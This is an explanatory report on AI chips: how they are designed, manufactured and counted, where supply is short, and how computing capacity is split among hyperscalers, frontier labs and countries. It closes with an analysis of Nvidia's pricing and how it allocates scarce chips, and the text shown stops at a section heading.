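# AI chip sales strategy and the concentration of computing power among firms and countries

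## What are AI chips, and why do so few firms supply them?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A few companies design them. The largest by far is Nvidia, an American firm that started out making graphics processors (GPUs) for video games. A single company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. Demand has exceeded supply since 2023, so Nvidia and its rivals have to choose which customers to serve first. Those choices, along with government export limits, strongly affect which firms and countries have enough computing capacity, or compute, to build the strongest AI systems.

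OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models are called frontier labs. Most of them rent compute from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre owners, which in the US are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips. Export controls forbid selling a product abroad or require a government licence for it. The United States has applied them to sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

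### What the chips do

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which breaks down into many small multiply-and-add steps. Few of these steps depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of simple cores can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores suited to more varied work. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also had tensor cores, which are specialised for matrices. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations. Later versions handle larger matrices and less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles the speed.

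To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds it large batches of data, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, for weeks or months. The size of the model and the amount of data determine the total arithmetic. The length of the run is that total divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the developer uses. A lab with half the chips needs about twice as long, or must do a smaller run. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips (cited in Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that by January 2026 Amazon and Anthropic had put about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips into two data-centre campuses.

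Running a finished model, or inference, uses the chip differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter in use from memory but does very little arithmetic with it. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's account, gives a figure of one or two operations per byte when few users share the chip, compared with the two or three hundred it could perform. Operators partly solve this by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. Memory speed still often sets the limit, and memory has fallen further behind arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out) took more than three years to double.

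The quality of AI chips matters as well as the quantity, because developers have limited money and electricity. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The 2024 B200 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the 2020 A100. A developer confined to older chips can compensate by using more of them, but only by paying more and finding more power. Chips and computing time already account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

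### From design to data centre

To design its Blackwell GPUs, which began shipping in late 2024, Nvidia's engineers specified what the chip should do, turned that into a model of its circuits, and used design software to produce a physical layout. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer and suits one manufacturing process, because it follows rules and data that the factory supplies for that process. A designer therefore cannot simply send the same files to another manufacturer. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in general sales, works the same way. Google and Amazon design custom chips, mainly for their own data centres, and share the work with other firms. Google sets the architecture of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip.

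TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Its machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer, etch away the exposed pattern, and repeat this with new layers through hundreds of steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two logic dies because the company's designs had nearly reached the largest area that the machines can pattern as one chip. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, also used to get logic dies from TSMC. US controls ended that, and Huawei now depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its Ascend chips.

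AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it and ship the stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the logic dies on a thin silicon wiring layer. This packaging process, which TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of American AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, when logic dies made up 13%. The B300, a 2025 upgrade of Blackwell, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200 that Nvidia introduced in 2024.

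Most Blackwell GPUs then go into racks of 72, which also hold ordinary processors and the links that let the GPUs work together. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble most of them. At about 1,000 watts per chip, the GPUs in one rack draw roughly 72 kilowatts, and the other equipment and cooling bring the total to about twice that. A buyer without enough power on site has to leave delivered chips in a warehouse.

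### Where capacity is short

A chip takes months to make. In its modelling, Epoch AI assumes that a chip's logic wafer is used about twelve weeks before the chip is sold, and its memory and packaging about eight weeks before. Adding capacity takes years, and output can grow only as fast as the step that is slowest to expand.

The slowest step in making AI chips has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks this shift through purchases by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and by the second half of 2025 the four were consuming almost the whole supply of HBM. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch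 AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Logic dies were less of a problem. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other buyers, such as makers of phone and PC chips, without waiting for a new factory. This is becoming harder as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and take a larger share of its output, leaving less for the designers to win from other buyers. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both advanced logic and CoWoS were in short supply by September 2026. TSMC's factories had run at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter, according to S&P Global (2026). In October TSMC told investors that it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, even after checking whether its customers' customers had the power and money to use the chips,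 according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

New factories would take years to relieve the shortage. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said a new factory takes two to three years, as t.media quoted him in 2026. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the full cycle, from developing a new process to producing with it in volume, at five to seven years. A 3-nanometre factory that TSMC added to its plans in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张's Chinese account of that month's call, *台积电法说会*. In the meantime, the company is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and it raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

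The timing of packaging expansion is harder to estimate. New plants take three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian trade report. Yet the packaging shortage of early 2025 eased within the year, which suggests that TSMC can extend existing lines much faster than it can open new plants. Even then, the machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The monthly figure in that title comes from industry talk, not an official target.

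TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, while the compute in newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most of the difference must come from better designs and a growing share of existing wafers going to AI chips, and only the design improvements can continue indefinitely.

### Why one designer leads

By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them. Nvidia designed about half of these, and its chips supplied over 66% of the AI compute in use. Scarce manufacturing limits how many AI chips exist, but it does not by itself explain Nvidia's large share.

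Software is part of the reason so few firms supply AI chips. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, comes with libraries of ready-made routines that Nvidia tunes for each new chip. Researchers write their code on top of these routines, and other researchers build on that code. Moving to another company's chip means replacing the routines, finding new bugs and retuning for speed, with the risk that an expensive training run fails. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without further work. Buyers therefore stay with their current supplier because switching would take too much work and money, a situation known as lock-in.

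In the best-known test of CUDA's advantage, *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (December 2024) spent five months on AMD's MI300X. On paper, the chip should have beaten Nvidia's on both specifications and cost of ownership, but its rated performance did not carry over to real training work, and they concluded that the "CUDA moat" was still there. The test covered only one chip and is now two years old. Since then, a good deal of frontier work has gone to chips that do not use CUDA. Anthropic is the dominant customer for Trainium, and Broadcom's shipments of TPU compute doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Lock-in is probably weak for a handful of very large buyers, who can pay engineers to rewrite their code, and strong for most others. Trainium fits this pattern, since Anthropic appears to have been the only large outside user of its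 second generation.

Nvidia also replaces its products quickly. The H100 reached customers in late 2022, the H200 in 2024, the B200 at the end of that year and the B300 in mid-2025. A rival that matches the current chip a few months late has to compete with the next one. This happened to AMD's MI325X, a counterpart to the H200. It was reaching customers in early 2025, when Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips already made up nearly 70% of the company's data-centre compute sales, and demand for it was weak. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market.

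Large, predictable orders also help a company secure manufacturing capacity. TSMC plans capacity with its customers years ahead, based on their product plans, and a newcomer must commit before it has any buyers. Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity. Amazon recently gained a larger share of 3-nanometre production for its own chips, but unlike a start-up, it can promise to buy everything it makes.

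### Counting unlike chips

Adding up compute across designers requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent, so the 1.3 million at the two Amazon campuses count as about 870,000.

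The H100-equivalent measures only rated arithmetic, a limitation that matters most for inference. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, as the think tank IFP points out, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. But the H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second and the H200 at 4.8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Reading them all for each token takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H200 about 15, which caps a single user's output at roughly 48 tokens per second on the H100 and 69 on the H200.

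A count in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. Large models run across many chips that exchange results at every step, and slow links leave the arithmetic units idle. The count ignores software too, so it includes a chip like the MI300X at its full rated speed, which users may not reach. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much the newest chips add for inference.

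## Who holds the world's AI compute?

American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71% at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. These figures measure ownership, but the owner of a chip is often not its user, and the chip may be located in a country where neither is headquartered.

### Four ways to count one chip

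An American cloud company could realistically own an H100, keep it in a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese firm. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, which created TikTok, is a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, some of it for Microsoft and Oracle.

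Epoch AI publishes separate data on the owners, users and locations of AI chips. *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips in the cloud company's total and uses "China" to mean companies based there. *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only five American labs. The chip in Malaysia would therefore appear as follows.

| Question | Answer for this chip | Place in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The American cloud company | In that company's total |
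| Who uses it? | The Chinese firm | Nowhere, because the data on users omit Chinese firms |
| Where does it stand? | Malaysia | Under Malaysia, if customs records caught the shipment |
| Where is the owner's head office? | United States | Outside the category for China |

A Chinese firm uses this chip, but none of the Chinese totals include it. It is also unclear which government controls the chip, since the United States can regulate its owner and Malaysia can regulate its site. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) show that counting by company headquarters can give very different results from counting by location. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters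 nor a site is enough to establish government control.

### Who owns the chips

Few owners publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by dividing chip designers' total sales among buyers. Researchers infer those totals mostly from revenue and average prices.

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Financial analysts have split that half among individual companies, and their figures imply that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of the revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI checked these shares against the companies' capital spending and raised Meta's to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia equipment would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which seemed unlikely when that spending was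 growing fast, presumably because of AI.

Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other customers, so they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If they make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, the correction is

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06. For custom chips, Epoch AI simply credits every TPU sold up to the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. It then runs a simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the median result with a 90% range.

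By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google owned roughly 5 million, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million. Outside the hyperscalers, CoreWeave had about 850,000, including chips still waiting for power. xAI, a frontier lab that has since merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000. All Chinese companies together had a little over 1 million, less than any one of the largest hyperscalers.

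Adding CoreWeave and xAI to the hyperscalers brings the American share to about 78%. Subtracting the Chinese share as well leaves about 17%, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown. Dozens of smaller neoclouds, American and foreign, may own most of that. Two owners' uncertainty ranges can overlap even when the smaller could not plausibly own more than the larger, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both owners' figures.

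Ownership became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025. The hyperscalers' 71% share was up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI first estimated a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. The exact level is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but the hyperscalers' share rose in both versions.

It is less clear what has happened since. Nvidia reported that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, which it will own rather than rent, and Epoch AI expected these to be 10% to 20% of 2026 production. But most TPUs probably still go to Google, and there are now many more of them. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half the compute of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

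### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures because they rent almost all their compute, while Google and Meta own a great deal of compute that their AI labs cannot use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

Each lab's share depends on how much compute was running, which was less than designers had sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips take one or two quarters to install, so that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation. The last column shows each lab's median as a share of those two totals.

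| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

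The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of operating compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that the five labs probably used under half, which still looks right unless installation takes as long as six months. Use is more evenly spread than ownership, since the largest owner has a quarter of the world's compute and the largest user uses perhaps an eighth.

OpenAI's figure is among the best supported, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could supply, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into compute. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack draws about 2,090 watts but is rated at 2.5 times the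 computing speed of an H100, so one megawatt supplies about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI rents both generations, and Epoch assumes that it added them in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025, was nearly the same, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from an OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Cheaper custom chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the mismatch, but OpenAI also had a reason to skew its estimate of a rival's capacity.

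DeepMind's and Meta's compute for frontier AI is hard to estimate because it depends on how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's models. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as search and advertising. Depending on the split, DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less. By outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and adverts, but the company moved sharply toward frontier AI later that year.

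The totals also depend on whether a lab's compute includes what Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but leaves it out for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter and widen its lead over DeepMind, which is otherwise well within the error range.

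Smaller developers, Chinese labs, openly released models, recommendation systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics probably account for most of the remaining compute. Epoch AI has not yet estimated Chinese labs' use in the same way.

The largest labs' share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, quadrupling in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI offers an illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. The labs did keep expanding in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed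 to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which moved compute from one frontier lab to another without a change of owner.

### Where they stand

About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The October 2026 estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, because customs records don't include the chips that China makes for itself.

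American companies own at least 78% of the world's AI compute, a larger share than is located in the United States. If both figures are right, these companies keep at least 6% of the world's compute abroad. The true amount could well be higher, because foreign companies may own some of the chips in the United States. However, the two estimates cover different periods, so the gap is only a rough guide.

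Customs records are a weak guide to who holds AI compute because their categories mix AI servers with other computer equipment. Countries also classify the same goods differently. Data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* cover three categories that include servers, GPUs and related parts. In one of these categories, the imports from Taiwan that the United States recorded in July 2025 were more than twice the exports that Taiwan recorded, but the two countries' totals across all three differed by only about 3%. Adding up all three categories would therefore have given a much more reliable estimate than using that one alone.

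### Why China has 5% by one count and 10% by another

The figure of just over 5% covers all of Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD officially sold to companies based in China, up to the end of 2025. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now lists separately. The 10% figure, which is approximate, covers all compute that ended up in China, whoever bought it, including Chinese-made chips. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, such as those in Malaysia.

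Smuggling could account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. Adding these to the million or so in the ownership count would raise China's share to 8–9%. The low and high ends of the estimate, 290,000 and 1.6 million, would give about 7% and 13%. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China.

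Customs data can capture smuggled chips only if someone declares them, which does seem to happen at the Chinese end. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Part of the remaining difference may come from the periods covered, or from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer whose chips the ownership data left out. Epoch AI has since added them to its sales estimates.

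The 10% figure is better for most questions about what China can build at home, because it includes smuggled chips, which work as well as legal ones. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, but its chips may not reach their rated speed in practice. Both shares count them at that speed, so even the 10% figure probably overstates China's usable compute somewhat.

China's position has weakened since 2022. At the start of that year, China and the United States had almost equal capacity in the Federal Reserve's tally of known AI clusters, which is based on Epoch AI data. By July 2025, the American clusters had nearly four times as much. China's share of ownership has also fallen, and its own production is too small to reverse this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The largest sites also differ widely in capacity.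 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### Europe, the Gulf, India and the rest

Much less is known about the other 18%. In the Federal Reserve's tally of known clusters for July 2025, the European Union had about 4% of the capacity. Countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, together had about 10%. The tally covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the sample is uneven. China's share of the tally is 18%, well above the customs estimate, even though the Federal Reserve regards its count of Chinese clusters as incomplete. Many American clusters must also be missing, so the European figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

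In 2025 about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from what it calls sovereign AI, a loose marketing term for projects meant to strengthen the AI capabilities or independence of countries other than the United States. Governments usually promote these projects and private companies own them. Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main sources of demand. It did not mention India or any Gulf state, which suggests that they were still fairly small buyers that year, at least through such projects.

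India and poorer countries also have little of the world's supercomputer capacity. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, high-income countries hosted 97% of the capacity of the 500 highest-ranked supercomputers in June 2025. All other countries, including India and China, hosted the remaining 3%. The ranking is a poor measure of China's capacity because Chinese operators have largely stopped submitting their machines, and it misses many commercial AI data centres. It is better evidence that most middle-income countries have very little capacity. Malaysia is an exception, but much of the capacity located there appears to serve foreign companies.

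Announced projects would spread compute much more widely. If developers completed everything in the Federal Reserve's data, the American share of known capacity outside China would fall from 83% in July 2025 to 54% in 2030. The EU's share would fall from 5% to 3%, and the rest of the world's would rise from 12% to 43%. But the data reflect plans as of mid-2025, and the 2030 total includes many projects with no stated completion date. Most of the increase outside the United States comes in the last three years of that period, when plans are least certain. War is a further risk for the Gulf. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

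## How does Nvidia set prices and decide who gets scarce chips?

Nvidia quotes a price for its chips and mostly keeps to it when orders exceed supply, so it must decide which customers to serve first. It could probably charge more, even though it already keeps about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit. Charging less than some buyers would pay gives the company a good deal of influence over who gets compute. It adds to that influence by investing in its customers and guaranteeing their debts and leases.

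### What Nvidia earns, and from whom

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%, so its products sold on average for about four times what Nvidia paid to have them made. Research and other operating expenses took another $8 of every $100 in revenue, which left $67 of operating profit.

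Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue. Secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, including neoclouds, government-backed projects and ordinary companies. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%, so the hyperscalers' share fell from a little over two-thirds to 56%. The share had already fallen by the July quarter, when hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of $89 billion, or 55%, as Estrada reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026).

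Even fewer companies pay Nvidia directly. Three of them, which Nvidia does not name, supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). A direct customer can be a server manufacturer that sells to several cloud companies, so we can't tell from these percentages who ends up with the chips.

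### Pricing when supply is fixed

A dominant seller normally raises its price by producing less than it could, but Nvidia already can't get enough chips made to meet demand. A seller in that position usually earns the most this quarter by charging the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly as many chips as are available. If it charges less, it has to ration chips, and some buyers willing to pay its price go without.

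Suppose a seller has 100 chips that cost $10,000 each to make, and four kinds of buyer want 200 in total. The table compares the market-clearing price of $50,000 with a posted price of $40,000, at which the seller fills half of every order. A buyer's gain is the most it would have paid minus what it paid.

| Buyer | Chips wanted | Most it would pay per chip | Result at $50,000 | Result at $40,000 |
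|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 60 | $60,000 | 60 chips, gains $600,000 | 30 chips, gains $600,000 |
| Frontier lab | 40 | $50,000 | 40 chips, gains nothing | 20 chips, gains $200,000 |
| Neocloud | 60 | $45,000 | No chips | 30 chips, gains $150,000 |
| Start-ups | 40 | $42,000 | No chips | 20 chips, gains $40,000 |
| Seller's profit | | | $4 million | $3 million |

The seller would not gain by charging more than $50,000. At $60,000 only the hyperscaler buys, and profit falls to $3 million. At $40,000 the seller also makes $3 million, but all four buyers get chips. The lab, the neocloud and the start-ups are better off than at $50,000, while the hyperscaler is no better or worse off, because it saves $10,000 on each chip but gets half as many. Together the buyers gain $390,000 from the lower price, much less than the $1 million the seller gives up. The other $610,000 is lost because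 half the chips go to buyers with less valuable uses for them. The neocloud can recover some of this loss by renting its chips to the hyperscaler, which has the most valuable use for them, and keep part of the difference in value.

At $40,000 a chip, the seller makes the same profit whoever gets the chips, so it could sell all 100 to the neocloud and the start-ups and shut out the hyperscaler without any immediate loss. A place in the queue is then worth up to $20,000 a chip to the hyperscaler, and the seller can award places to loyal customers or ask for something other than cash, such as a promise not to use a rival's chips. An auction would bring in more money but would remove this discretion.

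### Why leave money on the table?

Buyers of AI chips commit to land, buildings and power long before the chips arrive. Once a company has spent billions on a site, it can't easily walk away from a higher chip price, and if it expects the supplier to take advantage of that, it will build less or look for another supplier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, gave much the same reason for not raising quoted prices in *Jensen Huang*, an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he preferred to be dependable, and that a quoted price stays the same even "if demand goes through the roof". Nvidia benefits from similar restraint at TSMC. Huang said the two companies have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract, and that he sometimes gets the better of a deal and sometimes the worse.

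A higher price would also push more buyers to design their own chips. Suppose a custom chip costs $600 million to develop and $25,000 per unit after that. If an Nvidia chip of equal performance costs $40,000, the buyer saves $15,000 on each custom chip and recovers the development cost after 40,000 chips. If Nvidia charges $50,000, the buyer recovers it after only 24,000. Google and Amazon are far past either number, so Nvidia's price matters most for companies that have not yet decided whether to design their own.

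Huang told Patel that custom chips save little because the firms that help design them, such as Broadcom, have margins of about 65%, compared with about 70% for Nvidia. If production costs are equal, those margins imply a saving of only 14%. At the 75% margin Nvidia now reports, however, the saving would be 29%. Patel argued that a custom chip is worthwhile if it loses less in performance than it saves in price.

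Nvidia's large commitments to its own suppliers give it another reason to value steady customers. These commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. A year before, they were $50.3 billion, according to the company commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. At the October quarter's rate of spending on production, $390 billion would last more than three years, though less if sales grow as planned. Nvidia needs buyers who will still be ordering in 2028, and such buyers are probably worth more to it than a higher price for a year or two. Auctioning scarce chips would also attract regulators' attention, and Nvidia has already faced an antitrust investigation.

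Nvidia's forecasts are good evidence that its prices remain below the market-clearing level, at which demand would equal supply. In August 2026 Huang said that supply would let revenue grow by 70% in the next fiscal year and that demand was growing much faster, as Gerut reported in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026). Nvidia raised the figure to about 75% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The gap between demand and supply may be smaller than Nvidia's order book suggests, because a buyer that expects to get half of what it orders has a reason to order twice as much.

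Nvidia does raise prices. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial wrote in August that Nvidia was passing on the cost of memory through increases of about 15%, and warned that this was dangerous while customers' returns from AI were still unknown. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, expected the gross margin to dip to 71–72% and then settle at 72–73% as the increases took effect. If the 15% applied to every product, Nvidia would be passing on more than its extra costs. A product that sold for $100 and cost $25 to make would now sell for $115 and, at a margin of 72.5%, cost about $32, so its price would have risen by $15 and its cost by about $7. New products complicate the comparison, but the increases may also be closing some of the gap between Nvidia's prices and what customers would be willing to pay.

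### Huang's account of the queue

Huang told Patel that Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because both chips and data centres take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data centre isn't ready or lacks a component, Nvidia may supply someone else first so that finished chips don't sit idle. When Patel asked whether the highest bidder ever gets priority, Huang said, "We never do that." He also denied a well-known story that Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said the dinner took place, but they only had to place an order.

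The blogger thezvi, who owns Nvidia shares, doesn't believe this account. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he argues that a seller who didn't want to pick winners among its customers would allocate everything by price, raising it until the shortage disappeared. He also objects to Huang's use of "dependable", because a buyer can depend on Nvidia's price but, if the queue is long enough, can't depend on getting any chips.

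The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the commercial reasons given above for keeping prices down would apply even if Nvidia didn't care which customer came next in the queue. The objection about dependability seems economically sound to me, whatever Nvidia's motives. thezvi also thinks a strict queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries during the worst of the shortage, but he says he has no inside information, and Nvidia does not publish the order and delivery dates needed to check this.

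Even on Huang's account, Nvidia has considerable discretion in applying the readiness exception. Large data centres open in stages and often late, so at any moment several customers could plausibly count as ready or not ready, and Nvidia decides which of them qualify.

### Does Nvidia favour neoclouds?

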